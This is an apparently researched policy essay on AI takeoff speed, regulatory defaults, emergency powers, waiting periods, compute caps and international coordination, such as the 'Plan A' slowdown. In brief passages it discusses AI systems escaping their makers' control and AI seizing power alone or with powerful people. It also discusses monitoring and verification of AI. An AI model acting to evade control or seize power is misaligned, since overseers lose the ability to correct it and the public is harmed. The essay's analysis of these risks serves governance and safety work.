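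The default, meaning what happens if a regulator doesn't act in time, can matter more than the deadline. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set period, initially 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. After the disaster in Europe, Congress reversed the default in 1962, requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

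The same choice arises with a powerful AI model. If a company may use the model unless a regulator objects within 60 days, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through. If the company has to wait for approval, the regulator can block a safe model by not answering. A country could combine the two by holding the model until the regulator decides, but letting the company go to court if the regulator takes too long. Requiring approval is easier to defend when the harm could be permanent, since a company can recover from a late launch.

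Defaults can also help when legislators are unwilling to act. Members of Congress opposed closing military bases in their own districts, so Congress had trouble closing any. From 1990 it let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Opponents then needed a majority to block a list, and they never blocked one. An AI law could likewise let a technical body update safety requirements unless legislators vote to reject the changes. The EU already lets the Commission update its computing threshold in a similar way.

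Congress has to pass such a law first, though, and can repeal it later. The base closures worked because most members agreed that some bases should close and disagreed only about which ones. There is no comparable agreement on AI.

### Standing emergency powers

The 2008 rescue and the June order against Anthropic were fast largely because emergency laws already existed. A standing power for AI would define who can declare an emergency, on what evidence, what they can order and when the order expires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would go beyond the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders by letting the government block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

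Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) still supports the power, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own.

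Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress can end such an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has in practice needed enough votes to override a veto. Emergency powers over AI could instead lapse after, say, 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend them. A government could then act in a day without gaining indefinite control over what people may build. But a necessary order could lapse if the legislature couldn't agree to extend it.

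### Can AI speed up government?

AI can do much of the reading and writing involved in official work. It can sort public comments, check a draft law for conflicts with existing ones, compare rules between countries and watch for signs that a company is breaking the rules. In a negotiation, it could search many possible texts for one that every side might accept.

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government should start this work early but is falling behind. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would write most of the rules. Longstanding causes include outdated computers, slow purchasing and too few technical staff. Officials also get little reward for trying something new and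 may be blamed if it fails. Even so, civilian agencies reported more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

If AI progress keeps accelerating, being two years behind becomes a larger disadvantage each year. Vaintrob worries most about a government that delays and then rushes. In a crisis, agencies might install powerful systems without proper testing, and by then they could depend on a few suppliers. They might also be using a company's model to oversee that company. Vaintrob therefore recommends hiring technical staff, speeding up the purchase of systems that officials have already vetted, and keeping teams of outside experts ready to join the government in an emergency.

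The British government has tried an AI tool called Consult on one of the slow steps in lawmaking, sorting the responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 the Scottish government used it on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked the results and found them close to what human analysts produced. The British government estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations. But after the Scottish consultation closed in February 2025, ministers still had to decide what they wanted and lawyers had to draft a bill, which ministers introduced only in October.

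The gain from faster paperwork depends on how much of the process is paperwork. If AI can help with a share f of the work and does that share s times as fast, then:

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

The table applies this to the 30-month response lag used in the earlier model. It assumes that the steps happen one after another.

| Share of the process AI can help with | New lag if AI does it 5 times as fast | New lag if AI does it instantly |
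|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 months | 22.5 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 15 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 90% | 8.4 months | 3 months |

In that model, a response had to take effect within 19 months when AI progressed at 1.9 times the reference pace. A government could meet that deadline if AI did half of the work five times as fast. At ten times the reference pace, the deadline was 3.6 months, and AI would have to do nearly 90 percent of the work instantly.

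That seems out of reach for a democracy, because much of the remaining time goes to getting people's consent. Legislators can vote in an afternoon, but they need time to understand a bill, hear from the people it affects and bargain over it. If a machine wrote the bill and the public had a day to read it, the losers would have good reason to reject the result. Similarly, an AI system could monitor an agreement between rival governments around the clock, but each government would first have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the system.

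### Proposals to slow AI down

If institutions can become only somewhat faster, the alternative is to slow AI. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the ability to do this "capability restraint". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats it as one of three things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk.

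The idea gained wide support inside the industry on July 28, 2026, when employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at publication, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown on a particular date.

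Amodei went further in the November essay. His central proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend it. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for small parts of model development for years, so banning all such use would be impractical, and Amodei sees the wait as a way to set a limit. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

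Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, not to any incident, in a passage reposted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training as usual, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

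*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out precise rules for a waiting period. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version. The wait would start then and last ten days at first, perhaps rising to 90 later. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one named version to be used early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

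The rule has to stop companies from avoiding the wait by improving their models in small steps. Suppose it applies to any model at least five points better on some index. If each model is compared with the previous one, a company can make four improvements of three points each and never wait. Annawang's version compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second small improvement would bring the total to six points and trigger a wait.

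OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could manipulate the scores. For example, a model trained never to use the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable. They think the limit would help, but less than other measures.

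The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. In the simple formula described earlier, progress depends equally on labor and experiment compute. By that formula, if labor stayed the same, a company would have to cut its experiment compute to a quarter of its present level to halve its progress. If the cap also covered the computing power that runs AI researchers, cutting both inputs in half would be enough.

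Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, suggested capping the speed of growth. If, for example, countries allowed at most five years' worth of ordinary technological progress per calendar year, a law that took four years to pass would be out of date by 20 years' worth of progress. Without the cap, it would be out of date by 120 years' worth if progress were 30 times faster than usual, a case Finnveden considered. A cap addresses the mismatch more directly than any other proposal, but it would be very hard to enforce, because no government closely controls its country's growth rate and there is no agreed measure of technological progress. Growth could also be too late a signal, a problem shared by Christiano's definition of takeoff.

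The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that its definitions would criminalize AI that people already use. A ban has to cover precursor traits because waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late, but the earlier a trait appears in AI development, the larger the number of ordinary systems that have it. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

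### How much time would a delay buy?

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland explains that Anthropic delayed the training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods with existing models, and the run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts in January.

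The company loses the help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If, for illustration, the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days (42 × 0.06). Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to come near six weeks.

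A waiting period has a larger effect because each new model starts helping later, so the next one also arrives later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a separate run of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
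|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians, with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, while Amodei's would cover only much more capable models. The last column comes from the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation. That model had also underestimated the recent acceleration.

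In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the November proposals would not buy that much time, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A delay of 126 days, or about four months, would still be useful. In the earlier response-window model, a law was 11 months late at 1.9 times the reference pace, and the delay would make up a little over a third of those 11 months.

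A longer wait would gain more, and the AI Futures Project has discussed allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. But it would rather pause the research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks the United States should resume only if China refused to agree, and then as slowly as it safely could. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei agree on the waiting period, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody knows.

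### Who would agree to slow down?

If one company slows down alone, its competitors will catch up once the delay equals its lead. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American companies acting together could therefore slow down by perhaps a year at most before Chinese developers caught up, unless China slowed down too. Proposals to slow AI so that institutions have more time to respond depend on agreements between companies and between countries, which those institutions take a long time to make.

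Anthropic's own position shows how strong this constraint is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators by itself but wanted any further slowdown to cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic went somewhat further by announcing the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, but both steps were small enough that it probably wouldn't lose the lead by taking them.

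AI companies that try to agree on a slowdown may also break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

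A law would largely avoid this problem, because companies that each obey the same legal waiting period haven't made an agreement with one another. They are also generally free to lobby for such a law together. But relying on a law makes Congress more important, and Congress has yet to bring the much milder FRONTIER Act to a vote.

Lobbying for a law also invites the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. The risk is real for audits and risk assessments, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford more easily than a new competitor. A waiting period, however, would hold back the companies with the best models and give others time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei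 also opposes letting federal law override most stricter state laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to take these positions. A legislature could reduce the risk further by exempting small developers and letting people with no stake in the industry set the thresholds.

Rules made in advance can lose public support even without regulatory capture. Voters in 2028 might lose a product they rely on because of a threshold chosen in 2026, when nobody they elected made the decision. Requiring a later vote gives them a say but brings back some of the delay. A wrong threshold makes the problem worse, because each false alarm gives people a reason to ignore the next alarm.

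Supporters of early action can reply that one agreement made now may be easier than many made later. If governments would otherwise need five agreements during a takeoff, each with an independent 70 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). A single early agreement with a 30 percent chance would be more likely to succeed. Governments also don't know yet who will be ahead when the rules start to matter, which gives each of them some reason to accept limits that apply to everyone. But a single early agreement has to cover problems that nobody has seen yet, which may make it much less likely to succeed.

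The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. If they fail to reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member after six months. Governments first tightened the limits in 1990, the year after the protocol took effect. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries have to ratify. An AI agreement could start with a short waiting period and let its members lengthen it by the same kind of vote, while still requiring ratification for new restrictions.

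## Does fast takeoff make coordination failure more decisive or less relevant?

A fast takeoff would leave rival developers and governments almost no time to negotiate. Some people infer that coordination would stop mattering, since everything would depend on the first project to succeed, while others think it would matter more, since everyone would be stuck with whatever they had agreed on beforehand. The two sides often mean different things by "decisive".

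### Three meanings of "decisive"

Coordination failure is decisive as a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened had the parties made an agreement and kept it. Coordination is decisive as a remedy if someone could still improve it enough to change the outcome. The first can be true without the second. If a treaty would have prevented a catastrophe but no government would ever have signed it, its absence was a cause, yet working on it would have achieved nothing. The answer also depends on whether the agreement has to exist before takeoff or whether people could reach it once takeoff is under way.

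The two companies described earlier both skip six months of testing because neither can trust the other to wait. Suppose one of them loses control of its system three weeks into a takeoff. If the testing would have exposed the fault, coordination failure was a cause. A law requiring both companies to test could have been a remedy two years earlier, but probably nothing could have worked during those three weeks.

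Someone who calls coordination irrelevant may be thinking of the three weeks, while someone who calls it decisive may be thinking of the two years before, so their views can be compatible. The real dispute is over whether any achievable agreement would change what happens. That depends largely on how hard it is to align very capable systems.

### The case that it matters less

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. In a three-year takeoff, the rival reaches each stage three months later, so the two have similar systems for most of the period and each has to take account of the other. In a six-week takeoff, the leader finishes before the rival starts, so the rival's promises and safety standards don't affect the result.

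Outside institutions would have little more influence. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which took 44 days to appear, would have come two days after a six-week takeoff ended.

The outcome then depends on one team and one system. If the system is aligned and the people in charge of it are trustworthy, the world's failure to agree will have done no lasting harm. If it isn't aligned, a treaty among the developers who lost wouldn't help. On this view, anyone who wants to improve the odds should work on technical safety, or on making sure that a careful company leads, rather than on treaties.

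The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* partly agrees with this picture. It argues that a country two years behind in AI usually just has somewhat worse AI, and that only a takeoff so fast that the first developer past some threshold wins everything would be a true race. But everyone the blogger knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects the resulting system not to do what its makers want. This describes only one person's acquaintances, though there is a plausible reason for their expectation, since a developer whose system becomes vastly more capable overnight has had no chance to test it.

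If the winner of the race would lose control of its system anyway, the companies' incentives change. In the earlier example, each company most wanted to go ahead while its rival waited. A company that expected to lose control would rather wait, at least if its rival waited too. The two would then only need to convince each other that they both saw the danger. But if one company expects to keep control, it still has the old incentive, and the other then has a reason to go ahead as well.

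### The case that it matters more

The argument so far takes the leading project's preparation as given. But how long a developer tests its system, and how much computing power it devotes to safety, depend partly on what its competitors are doing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. If that pressure pushes the leader into takeoff with a badly tested system, a coordination failure will have caused the technical failure.

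Competition also affects who leads. If two companies are equally able and only one spends months testing each model before using it for research, the other will soon be ahead. A company with better researchers or more computing power can be more cautious without falling behind, so the least careful developer won't always lead. Still, without common rules, a fast takeoff is more likely to begin at a company that took fewer precautions than it would have liked.

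The prospect of a fast takeoff can do harm even if the takeoff never comes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the possibility of world dominance could set off an arms race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI first. A country that races risks losing control of AI, losing to its rival, or provoking a war. A government that thinks its rival is weeks from a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before the rival gains it.

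Not everyone thinks the advantage would be so large. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But governments can act on fears that turn out to be wrong. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American policy of trying to win such a race could start one.

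A fast takeoff removes the chance to correct mistakes. In a slow takeoff, two companies that skipped testing might be alarmed by a minor accident and agree to test the next model properly. In a fast one, there may be no next model to test. Coordination failure can therefore be just as much a cause of harm in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, but people have to remedy it earlier.

### Speed and difficulty

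A contributor to an AI safety forum has tried to work out how the role of governance changes with takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Governance here includes informal norms as well as laws.

| How hard alignment is | Main task of governance | In a slow takeoff | In a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training produces acceptable systems without special effort | Get people and AI systems to cooperate under shared rules | Works much as it does today, at least at first | Soon irrelevant, because AI systems replace or improve human institutions |
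| Developers can manage it, but only with careful work | Make sure that every early system goes through robust safety procedures | Useful before takeoff and in its early stages | Useful mostly before takeoff |
| It requires mathematical proofs that nobody can yet produce | Prevent people from building unsafe systems | Policing during takeoff has some chance of working | Useful only before takeoff |

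The contributor concludes that as takeoff gets faster or harder, governance before takeoff matters more and governance during it matters less. The contributor is responding to a common claim that governance is pointless if takeoff is fast, and admits that many measures suited to a slow, easy takeoff would be useless or even harmful in a fast, hard one. Other measures would help in either case, such as tracking large amounts of computing power, protecting AI companies against theft and building norms of careful testing.

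Another participant replied that speed and difficulty aren't independent. A shorter takeoff leaves less time to solve the same technical problem before someone releases an unaligned system. Reasons to expect a sudden jump in ability are often also reasons to expect alignment to be hard. In the standard example, human evolution, people's abilities grew abruptly and they then stopped pursuing the reproductive goals that natural selection had shaped them for. Safety methods that worked on AI before such a jump might likewise fail after it. The original contributor maintained that the two questions are distinct, even if their answers tend to go together.

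If fast takeoff and hard alignment tend to go together, the argument that coordination matters less becomes less comforting. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that takeoff is fast and a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent. If alignment is easy in only one fast takeoff out of five, that chance falls to 10 percent. That leaves a 40 percent chance that takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, in which case the only useful governance is what people put in place before takeoff.

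### Does a slow takeoff make coordination easier?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord favored a slow takeoff because it would bring wider concern, more safety work and more competitors. They weren't sure more competitors would be good overall, but thought this would at least make the world less vulnerable to the failure of any one system.

They concluded that people should push toward a slow takeoff whenever they can, but should aim today's technical safety research at a fast one, because extra work is worth more where little other work will get done. If researchers put 10,000 years of labor into safety during a slow takeoff and 100 during a fast one, one more year adds 0.01 percent in the slow case and 1 percent in the fast case.

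That reasoning doesn't apply to overall strategy, where Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against assuming a fast takeoff because the choice of strategy may affect its speed. A government that gave up on regulation because it expected a fast takeoff would remove one of the few things that might have slowed it.

Some people think a slow takeoff would make coordination harder. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that a slow takeoff would reduce accidents, because researchers could learn from each version, but would also prolong the competition that pushes companies to release unsafe models. The participant tentatively preferred a long wait followed by a fast takeoff. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would also bring warnings, which could persuade the main actors to stop rushing. The first participant agreed but thought, without being confident, that longer competition would do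 more harm than the warnings would prevent.

More competitors would also make any agreement harder to keep. If each developer has an independent 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 86 percent with three developers, 60 percent with ten and 36 percent with twenty. In practice, developers' choices aren't independent, because one company's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat, and inspections can raise everyone's compliance.

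Both sides can cite events from 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he wants to slow down because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. So a warning changed at least one important person's position, but competition continued, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

A fast takeoff might help governance in one way, by creating a clear line that nobody should cross without checking. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European physics laboratory, examined whether its particle collisions could cause a global disaster. In both cases people could name the dangerous event in advance and study it. Both reviews were reassuring, so we can't tell from them whether either project would have stopped if the result had been alarming.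 It is also doubtful that AI will have such a clear line, as the dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggests.

Even people who want a slow takeoff disagree about whether to slow AI down early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to regulate what they can see. Amodei makes a similar point about the pause campaigners wanted in 2023. He thinks models then were so weak that using them to study the alignment of powerful AI would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

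An early pause could make takeoff faster, because chips and other resources would pile up while developers waited. One commenter on the essay guessed that a pause might gain six months before takeoff and lose three during it. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thought that, for alignment research, time during takeoff was worth ten times as much, in which case the pause would gain 6 units of value and lose 30. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning shows why someone could favor a slow takeoff and oppose an early pause. Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely determines the speed.

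The best time to slow down may therefore be after takeoff has begun, but it is best to agree beforehand on how to do it.

### At which speeds do faster institutions help?

We can use the earlier response-window model to compare a reform that speeds up institutions with an arrangement already in force. As before, the danger gives three years' warning at the reference pace, and r is the speed of AI progress relative to that pace. The institution needs 30 months to respond. Suppose a reform cuts this to 18, perhaps by giving an agency more staff and letting it skip some procedural steps, while an arrangement already in force would take three months to detect the danger and apply an agreed limit.

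| r | Response window | No reform (30 months) | Reform (18 months) | Arrangement in force (3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 6 months early | 18 months early | 33 months early |
| 1.9 | 19 months | 11 months late | 1 month early | 16 months early |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 26 months late | 14 months late | about 18 days early |

At the reference pace, the institution already responds in time, so the reform only adds to its margin. When r is 1.9, the institution responds in time only with the reform. When r is 10, the reform makes a very late response somewhat less late, which helps little if the harm is permanent, and only the arrangement already in force is in time.

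The reform changes the result only when r is between 1.2 and 2:

warning ÷ old lag < r < warning ÷ new lag

Faster institutions therefore matter most at intermediate speeds, and agreement reached in advance matters most at high speeds. METR's estimate of 1.9 is within the range, near its upper end. If the true figure is 3, which METR considers possible, this reform wouldn't be enough, and the institution would have to respond within a year.

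What counts as an intermediate speed depends on the danger. With ten years' warning at the reference pace, the reform matters when r is between 4 and about 6.7. With one year's warning, the institution is too late even at the reference pace, with or without the reform. An official who thinks one, three and five years of warning are equally likely can average over them:

| r | Chance of responding in time without reform | With reform | With an arrangement in force |
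|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 3 in 3 |
| 1.9 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 3 in 3 |
| 10 | none | none | 2 in 3 |

The arrangement looks best at every speed because the model covers only timing. It assumes that governments managed to agree and that they chose the right limit before seeing the danger. When takeoff is slow, an ordinary law that takes effect in time may be better, because legislators know more when they write it.

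In the original example, even a three-month response is too slow once r exceeds 12. Beyond that point, only rules that require no reaction can help, such as a ban on taking some step before an inspector has approved it. In a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, lasting minutes to days, the outcome would depend entirely on such rules and on the safeguards inside the leading project.

A prior agreement to slow AI down can also make faster institutions useful again. Suppose r would otherwise be 10, but rivals have agreed to hold it to 1.9. The window grows from 3.6 months to 19. An unreformed institution is still 11 months late, while a reformed one is a month early. In this example, the institution acts in time only with both the agreement and the reform.

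The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown on roughly this scale. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, who helped write it, told reporters that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, and it depends on the two governments letting each other verify what they do.

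### Where prior agreement might not help

If ordinary training reliably produces aligned systems, an agreement on safety testing adds little at any speed. But a system that obeys its owners can also help them take power. Forethought's work on the intelligence explosion points out that a group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of AI seizing power by itself, since AI could seize power more easily with the help of people who were already powerful. Easy alignment therefore makes some agreements less important but makes others more important, such as limits on who may command the most capable systems, which would have to be in place early.

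At the other extreme, perhaps no realistic delay would be long enough to solve alignment. A few extra months would then only postpone the catastrophe, and the useful agreement would be one not to build superintelligence at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such an agreement. Countries would adopt it in stages, and it could last for decades. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would create some paths to authoritarian rule.

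In that case coordination would matter more than any technical work, but it would have to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If every decade carried the same risk, about one such agreement in eight would last thirty years intact. The risk might fall as countries got used to the arrangement, or grow as the technology became cheaper and easier to hide.

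Some people hope that a single responsible leader could make agreement unnecessary. A developer that is well ahead can stop and test without falling behind. Amodei argues that a leader can also pull its competitors toward better practices, though he admits in his November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field. The approach works only if the lead lasts at least as long as the safety work. A three-month lead is enough for two months of work, but not for the many years that Lifland expects.

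Sammy Martin has compared seeking a decisive lead with cooperation and with a global moratorium, and thinks seeking a lead is preferable when alignment is easy or moderately difficult. But seeking a lead might directly provoke a world war or produce unaligned AI ahead of schedule. To know which leader is responsible, outsiders would also want inspectors inside the company before takeoff, as Amodei now proposes, so even this strategy relies on some prior arrangement.

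The most serious difficulty is that an agreement may collapse under pressure and leave the world worse off than if nobody had made it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but let countries keep building data centers. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

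Plan A tries to prevent this by making the computing power easy to destroy. American data centers would stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would follow through. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, a government would have to start an exchange in which it would lose its own data centers too, and eventually most of its robots and chip factories. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheater to win. Forethought leans toward freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, although the resulting systems might be harder to monitor.

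Whether a fragile agreement is still worth having depends on how dangerous takeoff would be without it. If p is the chance that the agreement holds, then:

chance of a good outcome = p × chance if it holds + (1 − p) × chance if it collapses

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown and 20 percent with no slowdown. If an agreement to slow down has an even chance of holding, and its collapse means certain disaster, the chance of a good outcome is 47.5 percent, more than double the chance without an agreement. But at the same odds of holding, someone who puts the chance without a slowdown at 90 percent should accept the agreement only if the chance of a good outcome after a collapse is at least 85 percent. Optimists about AI therefore have much more reason to fear a collapse than pessimists do.

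The 95 percent is a supporter's estimate of the plan working as intended. The same post gives only 50 percent for a ten-year slowdown that relies on blunt limits on computing power and makes no exception for safety research. It also warns that a premature or badly run slowdown can do more harm than good, because it uses up political support and lets computing power accumulate. Martin similarly worries that a failed moratorium could hand the lead to the most reckless developers.

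A strong early agreement may also be impossible if governments will agree only in a crisis, as Chatham House suggests they might. A prior agreement would be most valuable at the same takeoff speeds at which a crisis is least likely to produce one in time.

Companies and researchers can do some of the preparation without a treaty. Jasjeet Sekhon, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants people to build the tools for slowing down before anyone needs them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wants AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved, according to an earlier version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If companies and researchers built and tested methods for checking what happens inside data centers, governments that became willing to act only in a crisis could use the remaining time to agree on limits.
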